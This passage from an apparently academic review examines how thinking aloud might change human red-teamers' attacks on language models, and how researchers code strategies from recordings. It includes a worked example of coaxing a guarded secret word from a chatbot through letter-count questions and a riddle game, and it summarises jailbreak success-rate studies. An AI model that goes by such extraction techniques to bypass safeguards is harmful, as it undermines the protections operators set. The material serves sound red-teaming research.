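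These figures suggest that people who report soon after a short task rarely claim to have looked at something they didn't. The figures are much weaker evidence that people report their reasons accurately, because an eye tracker can confirm that a user looked at the search button before the menu, but not that she chose the menu because the button seemed too obvious. The shoppers who chose stockings on the right could have described their eye movements accurately and still not known why they preferred that pair.

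Checking that what people say is accurate also doesn't reveal everything they leave out. In Alhadreti and Mayhew's study, each person who talked during the tasks revealed an average of 2.7 problems that evaluators would otherwise have missed, while each person who talked afterwards revealed only 1.0. The researchers suspected that people in the second group had noticed problems and then forgotten them.

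The remarks that are easiest to check may also be the least useful. Cooke (2010) found that at least 77% of what people said referred to things that eye tracking could easily show. Elling, Lentz and de Jong (2012), in *Combining concurrent think aloud protocols and eye tracking*, tested 60 people on informational websites and heard far more doubts, judgements and frustration than Cooke did. Those remarks add something to the video, but an eye tracker can't verify them, just as it couldn't verify a red-teamer's guess that a filter is blocking her.

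### Replays and chat histories

People remember more when they have something to remind them. The usual reminder is a video of the screen, sometimes with a moving dot showing where the person was looking. Hertzum cites a study by Olsen and colleagues in which people said more, and evaluators found more problems, with either kind of replay than with none. Elbabour, Alhadreti and Mayhew (2017), in *Eye Tracking in Retrospective Think-Aloud Usability Testing*, found that adding the gaze record helped people recall details and helped evaluators find additional minor problems. Elling and colleagues had found no such benefit in 2011.

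When Charoenpruksachat and Longani tested a simple mobile-style game, evaluators found an average of 6.0 problems per user with a replay and 4.3 when they asked questions without one. Hertzum considers questioning users without a replay risky because it comes close to an interview.

Replays make sessions longer and can be unpleasant to watch. In one study of a healthcare system, the work took about 41 minutes and the whole session 87. Franz and colleagues stopped the replay for three of five frail, elderly users because they found it stressful to see their own mistakes. Red-teamers would also have to read offensive or upsetting replies a second time.

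Ji and Rau tested a chatbot with 60 people, comparing thinking aloud while using it with using it in silence and then thinking aloud while looking at the chat history. They chose the history over a video to save time, and the whole session averaged 19.0 minutes, including the talk afterwards, against 19.3 minutes for people who talked as they went.

People who used the chat history made about 19 remarks each and those who talked during the task made about 22, but the difference was not significant. Explanations and descriptions of problems made up 32% of remarks in both groups. This is encouraging for red-teaming, where a chat history exists anyway and takes far less time to scroll through than a six-hour video. But Ji and Rau didn't compare the history with a video, so their study can't show whether it helps people remember as well as a video does.

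A chat history also leaves out things that a video would show. Suppose the red-teamer started typing a request for the first letter of the secret word, deleted it and asked for the number of letters instead. A video would remind her of the deleted request and the forty seconds she spent on the change, while the chat history would show only the question she sent and the chatbot's helpful answer. Knowing that the question worked, she may well remember being more confident in it than she was.

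Waiting longer before asking people to report their thoughts may do less harm than expected. Ohnemus and Biers found that people who reported 24 hours later talked for as long as those who reported immediately, and that their remarks were just as valuable to designers. But a remark can be valuable to a designer even if it misstates what the person was thinking the day before.

Asking people to talk afterwards can also disturb their work. Willis and McDonald found that people who reported after every task worked more slowly and made more errors than people who reported once at the end, though they also gave more explanations. One user said that while searching, "I had in the back of my mind that I needed to remember". As in Russo and colleagues' experiment, expecting to give a report can affect the work.

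### When an altered session is still useful

A usability evaluator can tolerate some of these effects because the goal is to find obstacles. If talking makes a user slightly clumsier and she struggles with a confusing label, the label is probably worth fixing anyway. The evaluator can also check a suspected problem against other data. One of O'Brien and Wilson's interviewees tested ideas from interactive sessions against web analytics, which record what visitors do on the live site.

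A developer who hires red-teamers is in much the same position. If explaining an attack aloud leads a red-teamer to a better one, the developer has still learned about a real weakness. A well-timed question from an evaluator might even be useful.

The order of the attempts, the changes of direction and the decision to stop are the findings in a study of how people discover attacks. If a question from the researcher prompts a red-teamer's third message, the recording shows what that person does when questioned. Showing that the attack works doesn't remove the question's influence on how the red-teamer found it, which is what the study is about.

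Red-teaming studies could easily adopt some habits from usability testing. One of O'Brien and Wilson's practitioners separated the remarks users volunteered from their answers to questions, and a researcher could do the same with a red-teamer's reasons. Researchers could also report which thinking-aloud method they used, as Murphy and Olmsted-Hawala recommend for usability tests, so that readers have some idea of how much help the red-teamers had.

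The number of problems found, the measure usability researchers rely on most, transfers less well to red-teaming. Van den Haak and colleagues found almost the same number of problems per student with either method, 13.9 and 13.6, so by that measure an evaluator could use either. But of the 72 different problems, 31% appeared only among students who talked while searching and 22% only among those who talked afterwards. Most of these were problems that few students had, so chance could explain much of the difference. A researcher who found a similar difference in red-teamers' attacks would need to know whether chance explained it.

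## How could narration change an attack on a language model?

Narration could slow a red-teamer down, interfere with her writing, make her search more systematic, suppress some of her hunches or make her worry about who is listening. Nobody seems to have measured these effects on people attacking language models, so the statements below about what red-teamers would do are predictions. They are based on evidence from other tasks, the closest of which is writing.

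### Fewer attempts in an hour

People who think aloud usually take longer to finish a task, so a red-teamer who narrates should make fewer attempts in a session of fixed length. Having fewer attempts would lower her chance of success even if each message she sent was the same as it would have been in silence.

Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of working, regardless of earlier attempts. A silent red-teamer who makes 40 attempts then has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^40). If talking slows her down so that she makes only 32, that chance falls to 81%. The drop comes entirely from her slower pace, but someone comparing the two figures might conclude that narration had made her worse at finding attacks.

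In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt works. The cost of losing eight attempts depends heavily on *p*:

| Chance that one attempt works | At least one success in 40 attempts | At least one success in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 21% | 18% |
| 3% | 70% | 62% |
| 5% | 87% | 81% |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

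(OpenAI's figure for planted instructions, an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 tries, works out at about 0.6% per try if the tries are independent.)

Under these assumptions, losing a fifth of the attempts lowers the success rate by at most about 8 percentage points. The drop is largest when silent red-teamers succeed about two times in three. If a large study found a drop of 20 points, then either talking had reduced the number of attempts by much more than a fifth or people had also tried different things.

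Going from 40 attempts to 32 means each takes 25% longer, slightly more than the largest average slowdown in Hertzum's review of usability tests. The 6% slowdown in the Game of 24 would leave about 38 attempts and an 86% chance of success. Narration can't slow the model's replies. If a reply takes up 30 seconds of a 90-second attempt, and talking makes the red-teamer's 60 seconds 25% longer, the red-teamer can make 34 attempts in an hour, with an 83% chance of success.

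The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent. A red-teamer learns from refusals, so the eight attempts she never gets to might have been her best informed, and the loss would then be larger than the formula gives. Most participants in the Korean study of stereotypes improved quickly after their first success, which is some evidence that later attempts are better. But the last eight could equally be rewordings of an idea that was never going to work, in which case she loses nothing by not making them.

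The prediction is wrong if narrators send as many messages an hour as silent red-teamers. If they send fewer messages and each one is also less likely to work, slowness can't be the whole explanation.

### Writing and talking at once

Studies of writers are more relevant to red-teamers than studies of anagrams, because a red-teamer composes messages. While she thinks aloud, she has to produce words for both the chatbot and the recorder. If these tasks compete, her messages should come more slowly, with more false starts and plainer sentences. Narration would hardly affect a one-line question about the number of letters in the secret word. It might make a long message in the voice of an invented character considerably worse, because she has to keep up that voice while speaking in her own.

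Ransdell (1995), in *Generating Thinking-Aloud Protocols*, had college students write a letter to a close friend while thinking aloud, silently, or silently with a report afterwards while watching a replay. Those who thought aloud produced fewer words and clauses per minute, but their letters were not reliably shorter and their sentences were about as complex. If narration affected red-teamers the same way, those with a time limit would write fewer messages, but the messages would not be worse.

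In a longer study, even the slowdown disappeared. Levy and Ransdell (1995), in *Is writing as difficult as it seems?*, studied ten undergraduates who enjoyed writing and came to the laboratory weekly for 12 weeks. In most sessions they had 40 minutes to write something fit for a magazine like *The New Yorker*, on a title they hadn't seen before. The computer beeped at random, and from the fourth week the students had to press a foot pedal at each beep, so that slow responses would show when writing was taking up their attention. From the fifth week they also thought aloud, and the experimenter said "keep talking" after about ten seconds of silence.

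Most of them needed a lot of coaxing for the first few minutes. After that, they wrote as many words in the time they spent producing text as before, and their response times to the beeps changed by less than 50 milliseconds.

The result is encouraging, but it rests on only ten people. All of them wrote silently first and talked later, so practice could have hidden a negative effect of talking. By the tenth week, the students were making 33 meaningful revisions and 67 superficial ones per document, up from about 20 of each. Levy and Ransdell had no group writing silently over the same weeks, so it is unclear whether practice or talking produced the extra revisions. A red-teamer who edits her messages more before sending them would be working differently even if she sent the same number.

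The clearest signs of interference come from people writing in a foreign language. Yang, Hu and Zhang (2014), in *Reactivity of concurrent verbal reporting in second language writing*, randomly assigned 95 Chinese learners of English to write an argumentative essay in silence, while thinking aloud, or while thinking aloud and commenting on their own thinking. They adjusted for differences in an earlier essay. Most measures, including accuracy and overall quality, showed no effect. But both groups that thought aloud had more dysfluencies (in this field, usually words the writer changes or crosses out), and their sentences tended to be less varied. Only the group that commented on its own thinking took significantly longer.

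False starts might not matter much, because a red-teamer can fix a message before sending it. Less varied sentences could matter more. One jailbreaker interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* wrote to models as a professor would write to a student, with correct capitals and spelling, and was convinced that this affected the answers. That was in early 2023, but if wording still affects replies at all, a good idea could fail because narration made the red-teamer word it slightly worse, and she might then drop the idea.

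She also has to read each refusal and revise her message in response. Sachs and Polio (2007), in *Learners' Uses of Two Types of Written Feedback*, studied a similar task. Fifteen adults learning English compared their own writing with an expert's reworded version, then later revised it. Their revisions were less accurate when they had thought aloud during the comparison. Participants had apparently been memorising the reworded text, so Sachs and Polio changed the design to discourage this in a second experiment with 54 people. They report harm from thinking aloud only for the first experiment.

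Ericsson and Simon's exception for heavy memory load would explain that difference. A red-teamer who can still see the refusal on her screen should mostly avoid this effect. It would be more likely in a voice conversation with a model, though she couldn't narrate during her own turn there.

If narrated messages are as long, varied and carefully worded as silent ones, then speaking and writing don't compete enough to matter. The writing studies suggest this result is more likely when people simply think aloud in their first language, at least once they have practised.

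### A tidier search

A red-teamer who has to give reasons might change one feature of the message at a time and finish with one idea before starting another. Ericsson and Simon made a general version of this claim in 1998, writing that requests for explanations led people to use "more orderly and rigorous strategies" that were easier to communicate, and altered the sequence of their thoughts. *Think-aloud interviews* (2019), a paper on students' statistical reasoning, quotes this passage and cites advice from Adams and Wieman to save all follow-up questions for the end of an interview.

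Red-teamers have plenty of room to become more methodical. One participant in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* planned attacks like a spreadsheet, with 10 or 20 approaches along one side and groups a model might be prejudiced against along the other, and tried the combinations to see where the model failed. Another described throwing things at a wall to see what stuck, and a third compared the work to hacking at something with a machete. Many participants said they ought to keep better records. People who already feel they should be more methodical will probably become so when asked to account for what they're doing.

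A tidier search may find some weaknesses and miss others. Suppose the secret-word chatbot gives facts about the word to anybody who asks in French. A red-teamer who asks the same question in one language after another will discover this, and will know that French made the difference. But if the chatbot gives the word away only when a user asks it to write a limerick about its day, nobody will find that by starting from "What is the word?" and changing one thing at a time. Someone who is fooling around might well stumble on it.

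There is little direct evidence that talking makes people more methodical at this sort of work. The gaze measurements in the code-breaking game showed some sign of this effect, but the other measures didn't confirm it. In *PointAloud* (2026), people who tried a design tool that recorded their spoken thoughts said that talking made them more reflective, but that is their own impression.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports that people who did more of their reasoning in typed messages to an AI assistant later did better without it. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.35 after allowing for how much they wrote, and 0.18 in a second study, which used the game Connect Four. Putting reasoning into words may have helped them learn, or people who reason well may also tend to write their reasoning down. Typing is a poor model for spoken narration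 here, because a red-teamer who typed her reasoning into the chat would show it to the target and so change the attack, whereas the target doesn't receive what she says aloud.

This effect should depend on the instruction. Red-teamers who have to give reasons should search more methodically than those who only say what comes to mind, who should search much like silent red-teamers. If all three groups switch between approaches equally often, the prediction is wrong. If people who only say what comes to mind are as methodical as those who give reasons, then either people explain themselves without being asked or Ericsson and Simon drew the line between the two kinds of talk in the wrong place.

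### Instructions and simulated red-teamers

Asking red-teamers to think aloud adds to their instructions, so the experiment on instructions by Feffer and colleagues is relevant, even though its attackers were language models. The researchers took five real instruction sheets written for people, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan, and had a small model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrite each one for different harms at three levels of detail. The same model then wrote the attacks and refined them against five openly available models, including itself. A Google model judged the replies.

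Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. It was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium ones and 19.2% for long ones. Naming the harm more precisely made attacks less successful for physical harm and for harm to people's autonomy. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded more often with the vaguest and the most precise instructions than with the ones in between. The general patterns held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a much stronger model.

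There is little reason to expect the result for instruction length to apply to people. If it did, adding a paragraph about thinking aloud could change the success rate just by making a medium-length instruction sheet long. Feffer and colleagues suggest that long instructions give the attacking model material to build a jailbreak from, and that definitions may set off refusals. A person doesn't need the instruction sheet for material in the same way, and has no refusal training for a definition to trigger.

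The evidence on length, examples and definitions is also weaker than the evidence on the type of harm and its precision, which the researchers varied deliberately. Examples and definitions came with the five original sheets, so other differences between those sheets could explain the results. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that simulations are no substitute for research on people.

The better reason to expect an effect on people comes from research on instructions to be creative. Feffer and colleagues cite work going back to 1957 in which such instructions could help people produce ideas, though later research found that this depended on what other constraints they had. Red-teamers told to "say whatever comes to mind" may infer that stray ideas are welcome, while those told to "explain your strategy" may infer that they ought to have one. The instructions could therefore change the attacks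 before anybody starts narrating.

### Hunches that are hard to say

*Summon a Demon and Bind it* includes "intuition", "experiential knowledge", "accidental discovery" and "randomness" among the labels for its interviews. One participant said that much of the skill lay in "snap judgments about what techniques will work". Another objected to the idea of a toolbox, because people know what a tool does. He thought of his techniques as a pile of powders and potions with unknown contents.

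The labels show that red-teamers talk about intuition, but their best attacks may not depend on it, since people often credit instinct for what comes from practice or luck. But if some good attacks start as hunches, narration could suppress them. Suppose a red-teamer reads the chatbot's latest refusal and something in its tone makes her want to ask for a rhyme, though she can't say what. She also thinks of asking for the first letter, and has a good reason for that. With a recorder running, she may ask for the first letter because she can explain it, and by the time the chatbot refuses, the feeling about the rhyme has gone.

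She might instead ask for the rhyme without saying why. The recording then has a gap, but the attack is the one she would have made in silence. Only the first outcome is reactivity, but researchers could easily confuse the two because the recording contains no hunches in either case.

The laboratory evidence on wordless thinking is mixed, and none of it comes from tasks that end with the person writing a sentence, as every attempt on a chatbot does. A hunch that a red-teamer types as a question within ten seconds isn't wordless for long. It is also easy enough to say "no idea why, let's ask for a rhyme" if the researcher has made clear that such remarks are welcome.

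The danger should therefore be greatest for experienced people who have to justify each message, because they rely most on recognising patterns, and having to give reasons affects the steps they can't report. When they only have to think aloud, they may just go quiet for a moment and type. This worry is unfounded if experts who give reasons still try as many odd, unexplained things as experts working in silence.

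### Being heard

The effects described so far could occur even if the red-teamer expected no one to listen to the recording. Others depend on who the red-teamer thinks will listen, and these may be the largest, because an attack can involve writing things that a person would never say in front of other people.

The simplest way narration could change an attack is by embarrassing the red-teamer. People who think aloud often read out what they are typing, so a red-teamer testing for prejudice would have to say her test insults aloud, possibly to a researcher from the group they target. Milder techniques can be awkward too. The interviewees for *Summon a Demon and Bind it* listed servile wording among their techniques, and grovelling to a chatbot feels sillier aloud than on a keyboard. Narrators would probably avoid such messages, soften them, or type them in silence and resume talking afterwards.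 Typing in silence would leave a gap in the recording but wouldn't change the attack.

One of those interviewees talked about subjugating AIs and later asked the researchers not to attach his name to the remark. They removed even his participant number. The interview was about attacks he had already made, so his second thoughts could not change them. Someone who has the same second thoughts while narrating a session can still choose a different attack.

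A user of the tool in *PointAloud* called thinking aloud "a little bit of a vulnerable thing to do" and had feared being judged, but later came to see it as useful. The tool displayed people's speech as text while they worked. Most ignored the text as they spoke, but it made them aware that the tool was recording them and encouraged them to speak clearly. Clear speech is closer to explaining than to thinking aloud, which is a good reason not to show red-teamers a live transcript.

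Red-teamers may also withhold their methods. The jailbreakers in *Summon a Demon and Bind it* shared theirs openly, but a study that recruits from public discussions is unlikely to reach people who guard their techniques. A red-teamer who hopes to win a contest prize has a reason not to show her best attack on a recording that other people will study, and one under a nondisclosure agreement may not be allowed to show hers. Leaving out the attack changes the session, but using it without explaining how it works only makes the recording less informative.

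Other people enjoy an audience. One interviewee, who had done improvised comedy, treated publishing his exchanges with models and watching people respond as part of the play. Another mentioned a post about ChatGPT that 100,000 people had seen. With a listener in the room, they might choose attacks that make a good story over a tenth dull rewording, which is sometimes the one that works. They might also try harder, as Russo and colleagues suspected their students did with the gambles.

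Ransdell measured how much of each letter referred to being in an experiment, as one sign that the writer was aware of an audience. The share was the same whether or not people talked while writing. This is mild evidence against a large effect, but a letter to a friend contains little that the writer would want to hide from a psychologist, and people can censor themselves without mentioning the experiment.

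If having an audience changes red-teamers' attacks, the effect should vary with who is listening, even when the narration stays the same. Red-teamers might narrate to a researcher beside them, to their employer, or to a recorder whose audio only a transcription program will process. If their attacks are the same in each case, being heard doesn't matter much. Comparing narrators with silent red-teamers would miss anything both groups hold back because their sessions are logged.

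Asking red-teamers whether narrating affected them can't replace such a comparison. Yeldham and Chen (2025), in *Are L2 listener verbal reports reactive?*, set out to reconcile two earlier studies of people listening to a foreign language. In one, three learners felt that giving spoken reports had affected their listening, while the other, an experiment with the same kinds of report, found no effect on comprehension. People can also keep misjudging their own work. Levy and Ransdell's writers overestimated how much time they spent revising, and their estimates didn't improve over ten weeks of writing.

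### Words already, and time to spare

Much of this may apply only weakly to red-teaming a chatbot. The task already consists of putting ideas into words, so narration adds little translation. The red-teamer also has to wait for the model to answer, and can talk then without interrupting the attack.

Levy and Ransdell cite Ericsson and Simon for the view that talking doesn't change how people do tasks with a verbal component. The gambles in Russo's study were an exception, but the writing studies mostly support this view. People who simply think aloud in their own language seem to write about as well as they do silently, though sometimes more slowly.

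The pauses in a chat leave less room for narration than they seem to. Chatbots usually display an answer as they produce it, so the red-teamer spends much of the wait reading and judging it. She also thinks while she writes. Levy and Ransdell's writers typically typed for about seven and a half seconds at a stretch, then planned, reread or revised for two or three seconds before going on. *Pauses in written composition*, a study of 101 students' keystrokes, notes that much earlier research treats pauses during writing as signs of higher-level thinking. If that is right, a pause in the middle of a message is a bad time to ask her to talk.

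People who think aloud still leave most of their pauses silent. *Writing-to-Learn Research*, a set of seminar slides (Baaijen, 2007), describes 24 Dutch pupils aged 15 and 16 who thought aloud while typing essays. Speech filled about 15% of their pauses on average, from 5% for the quietest pupil to 30% for the most talkative. The count covered pauses of at least two and a half seconds, which lasted 11 seconds on average. So little talk leaves plenty of room for undisturbed thought, which helps the reply. It also means that a researcher who hopes to hear the reasoning behind each message will hear little of it.

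Longer waits bring a different problem. An agent can work for minutes before it returns a result, and a red-teamer attacking it may have nothing to read in the meantime. Talking during the wait doesn't reduce the number of attempts she can make or interrupt her writing. But she doesn't yet know the result of her last message, and the researcher says "keep talking" whenever she stops. She will very likely start explaining why she sent it, and the reason she comes up with may determine what she sends next.

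## How are strategies identified from a recording?

Researchers identify strategies by matching what a red-teamer said with what she did, labelling each segment of the recording, and checking that someone else would choose the same labels. They can then map how she moved from one strategy to the next. At each step, they can miss a strategy she had or credit her with one she didn't have.

### Turning speech into text

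Many researchers now leave transcription to software such as OpenAI's Whisper. Whisper transcribes speech well but sometimes produces fluent sentences when nobody has spoken. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites one study in which about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained unsupported text, more often in recordings with long pauses. In another, Whisper produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) found that changing the software's settings helped only a little.

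The transcription model Whisper often produces phrases like "Thank you" from silence. This matters more for think-aloud recordings than for interviews because they are full of long pauses. Some invented phrases are easy to catch, and Wurgaft and colleagues threw out recordings whose whole transcript was one of them. An invented "okay" just after a refusal would do more harm, because it would look like the red-teamer's reaction. Somebody should listen to the audio around each message and each long silence.

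Red-teamers may also read the chatbot's replies aloud. In *Mapping the Distribution and Depth of Metacognitive Processes in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (Li and Liu, 2026), 79 undergraduates thought aloud for 90 minutes while planning a lesson with a chatbot, and were told to read its answers out. The surviving records don't show whether anybody removed those passages before the analysis, so some of what was counted as the students' thoughts may be the chatbot's sentences. Comparing the transcript with the session log should catch most of these sentences.

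### Matching remarks to messages

The audio and the log usually run on different clocks. In *Using Think-Aloud Data to Understand Relations between Self-Regulation Cycle Characteristics*, Borchers, Zhang and colleagues (2023) aligned the two for recordings of ten students who used chemistry tutoring software. For each recording, one researcher found a logged action on the screen video and noted its time in both the video and the log, which matched the records to within a second. The team then joined everything a student said between one action and the next into a single passage.

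A passage of speech between two actions could belong to either. Borchers and colleagues used such passages to predict whether the student's next step would be correct. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols*, drew on the same ten students but attached each passage to the action before it. When a red-teamer attacks a chatbot, its reply arrives between her two messages, and the reply's time stamp helps show which message she is talking about. Anything she says before the reply appears is probably about the message she has just sent. Afterwards, she may be judging that message, planning the next one, or both.

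Some remarks make sense only with the screen in view. The design tool in *PointAloud* links each remark to the position of the mouse pointer, which would help in interpreting a remark like "not that one again".

### Cutting up the talk and labelling it

Coders, the people who label the transcript, first divide it into segments that each express one idea. The number of segments depends heavily on how finely they divide it. In *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols*, Lim, Bannert and colleagues (2021) obtained 17,477 segments from 29 students in 45-minute sessions, about 600 each. Li and Liu kept 193 from their 79 students, fewer than three each, in sessions twice as long. Lim's team counted every passage a student read aloud, while Li and Liu kept only planning, checking and changes of course. The number of "strategic remarks" in a session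 therefore means little unless the researcher publishes the rule for what counts as a segment.

The labels come from a codebook, which gives each label a definition, examples and rules for doubtful cases. A researcher can adapt a published list, such as the 12 strategies in *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, or develop labels from some of the recordings and test them on the rest. In Li and Liu's codebook, a sentence with both a judgement and a change of course became two segments if each part made sense alone.

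Li and Liu labelled the speech and the chat log separately, using the same scheme, and treated neither as the correct version. When students checked their work, they stated the standard they were applying, or went further, in 67% of the spoken segments and 41% of those in the log. When they changed course, the log was more explicit, at 69% compared with 55% for speech. These figures are only a rough guide, because the segments were pooled and some may be chatbot text read aloud. They do fit the expectation that people often judge a reply without typing their judgement, and revise a request without explaining why.

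### Six attempts at a secret word

Suppose the red-teamer returns to the chatbot, whose secret word is now "lantern". She sends six messages in one conversation, and each counts as an attempt. The coder has four labels. *Direct* means asking for the word, *fact* means asking for information about it, *game* means setting up some kind of play in which the chatbot might reveal it, and *guess* means naming a candidate.

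| Attempt | Remark before sending | Action | Reply | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Just ask" | Asks for the word | Declines | Direct |
| 2 | "It's guarding the word, not the length" | Asks how many letters it has | Seven | Fact |
| 3 | "Facts work. First letter" | Asks for the first letter | Declines | Fact |
| 4 | "Enough letters, let's make it a game" | Asks whether the last letter is N | Declines | Speech: game; action: fact |
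| 5 | "It'll relax if we're playing" | Asks for a riddle whose answer is the word | Gives a riddle about a light with a handle | Game |
| 6 | "Lantern? Seven, yes" | Asks whether the word is "lantern" | Confirms it | Guess |

The fourth attempt is hard to code because she announces a game and then asks about a letter. She may have changed her mind while typing, she may think of yes-or-no questions as a game, or she may have said the first thing that came to mind because the researcher had just told her to keep talking. The coder may still want to believe the remark, since it is her own account of what she was doing.

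The coder should enter both labels, flag the mismatch and look for other evidence. If the screen video shows her typing an invitation to play and deleting it, she probably meant to start a game and then changed her mind. Her remark before attempt 5 is weaker evidence, because by then she had seen the refusal. If it's still unclear which label is right, the researcher can keep both and run the rest of the analysis once with each.

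Hiding the model's replies from the coder at first also helps. A coder who knows that the riddle worked may read a cleverer plan into "It'll relax if we're playing" than one who doesn't. The coder can look at the replies later if a remark makes no sense without them.

### Would another coder agree?

If two people label the same segments independently, the share on which they agree is easy to calculate but flatters them, because they would agree on some segments by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives the formula as

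κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the agreement observed and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each mark 20 of 100 remarks as stating a plan. There are 12 remarks that both mark and 72 that neither marks, so they agree on 84 and the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.84. If each had marked a fifth of the remarks at random, the probability of both marking a given remark would be 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the probability of neither marking it would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Although the coders agreed on 84% of the remarks, they achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

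The agreement score depends on how "chance" is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions, including one in which each coder tosses a fair coin. Under that definition, Pₑ is 0.5 and the same two coders would score 0.68.

Published figures for think-aloud studies are often higher. The two coders of the chemistry recordings reached kappas between 0.77 and 1.00 on 162 passages, after two rounds of practice. Li and Liu report 0.85 to 0.90 for their labels but give no figure for agreement on where to divide the transcript. Kappa compares the coders' labels on the same segments, so it can miss a good deal of disagreement about where one idea ends.

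Discussion between coders can also inflate the agreement figure. For *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), three people coded conversations in which users pushed back against language models. Their agreement, on a related scale called alpha, was 0.46 when they worked alone and 0.79 after one person had ruled on their disagreements. The second figure largely measures how consistent that person's rulings were, so a red-teaming study should report the first.

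Coders who independently agree can still be wrong. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had three trained people and five language models apply 72 labels to about 2,500 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the people's sets of labels overlapped with one another by 0.52 on average, and with the models' sets by only 0.30. An expert who compared pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them preferred the people's 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%, which is no detectable difference. Most researchers would have concluded from the overlap alone that the models had done worse. For several labels, the people agreed on a reading that the expert rejected.

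That was one expert's opinion, so it doesn't establish the right answer either. Researchers can also check the coding by showing the coded session to the red-teamer afterwards, although her memory has the limits that usability researchers found in retrospective reports.

### Mapping the moves

Once every attempt has a label, the researcher counts how often each label follows every other label. Six attempts give five moves from one attempt to the next. The researcher has two versions of the counts because of the fourth attempt.

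| Move | Using her action at attempt 4 | Using her speech at attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct to fact | 1 | 1 |
| Fact to fact | 2 | 1 |
| Fact to game | 1 | 1 |
| Game to game | 0 | 1 |
| Game to guess | 1 | 1 |

Dividing each count by the total number of moves out of the same label gives a transition probability. She followed a question about facts with another one two times out of three if the labels are based on her actions, and one time out of two if they are based on her speech. She gave up on facts after two refusals by the first labeling and after one by the second. If the study is about how soon people drop a failing idea, its result depends on how that single doubtful attempt is labeled.

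Saqr, Kaliisa and colleagues (2024), in *Transition Network Analysis*, turn such probabilities into a map, with a point for each label and arrows whose thickness shows how likely each move is. To find which arrows are reliable, they use a bootstrap, in which they repeatedly draw new samples from their own data and keep the arrows that consistently reappear. They applied this to 10,543 chat messages from 191 students. Their nine labels allowed at most 81 arrows, and the bootstrap removed 42. Most of those were weak, but some had looked fairly strong. One red-teamer's afternoon provides far less data, so a map of it can only describe what happened in that session.

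The method also assumes that the next move depends only on the current one, but a red-teamer's next message also depends on the reply and perhaps on something she noticed an hour ago. A researcher can partly fix this by including the reply in the label, so that "fact, answered" and "fact, refused" become separate labels. However, this turns four labels into eight, which raises the number of possible transitions between them from 16 to 64, and the study then needs far more attempts to estimate how often each one occurs.

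Some mapping software simplifies its maps by deleting rare events. Lim and colleagues used Fuzzy Miner, which merges less important events that are closely connected and drops those that are neither important nor well connected. This produces a readable map of how students usually learn. In red-teaming, the software could drop an unusual idea that somebody tried once and that worked.

Maps are most informative when they compare two kinds of behaviour. Zhang and colleagues studied students who "gamed" the chemistry software by guessing rapidly or exploiting its hints, which loosely resembles red-teaming. They used the logs to identify gaming in 39 of 117 stretches of eight actions, then examined what the students had said. Students talked more while gaming, averaging 105 words per stretch against 74 otherwise, which suggests that they were still thinking. They also read out or restated what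 the software had told them in 46% of gaming stretches, against 24% of the others. On the map, the arrow from taking in information straight to acting on it was more than twice as strong during gaming.

The students also mentioned plans less often while gaming, but that finding rests on about 8 stretches against 21, and the published margin of error is far too narrow for such small numbers. The whole comparison is tentative because it included only ten students. Still, the log alone would have shown their guessing but not the attention behind it.

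### What made the attack work?

The red-teamer said the chatbot would relax if they were playing, and just afterward it gave her the riddle. The recording shows that she had the idea before the success, but it doesn't show that the idea caused it.

A message that worked might have failed a minute later. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small, openly available models, 20 times each under different random settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different kinds of response, such as a refusal one time and an answer the next. Some of that variation came from the AI judge that classified the responses, which agreed with a second judge at a kappa of only 0.62. The models were much weaker than a leading chatbot in late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over.

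When a model's replies vary, a red-teamer who keeps trying will eventually get a lucky reply, and whatever she said just before it will look like a winning strategy. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent each of 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak added, 50 times to an old Llama 2 model with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model with a similar number of tries, though with a different judge.

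Several things changed between attempts 4 and 5. Besides proposing some play, she stopped asking about letters and asked for a piece of writing, and the conversation was slightly longer by then. Any of these might have mattered. The fact-finding she had abandoned also helped, since she used the seven letters from attempt 2 to check her guess.

Studying only the successes makes it even harder to tell which strategies work. Imagine 20 recordings that end with the model saying the word. In 12 of them, the last strategy the red-teamer mentioned was a game, and in 5 it was asking for facts. Games seem more effective. But suppose that, across all the recordings, people tried games 120 times and asked for facts 25 times. Games worked 10% of the time and asking for facts worked 20%. The recordings include the failed attempts, but a researcher who collects only accounts of successful attacks never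 sees them.

Counting failures as well as successes still doesn't prove that a strategy causes success. In the Game of 24, Wurgaft's participants solved 65% of problems when they mentioned one intermediate goal, such as making a 12, and 53% when they mentioned none. Working backwards from a goal may help, or people who are good at arithmetic may be more likely to do it, or people may do it more on some problems than on others. Participants who mentioned more than one goal solved only 47%, which probably reflects how stuck they were more than the value of goals.

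### Repeating an attempt and changing one thing

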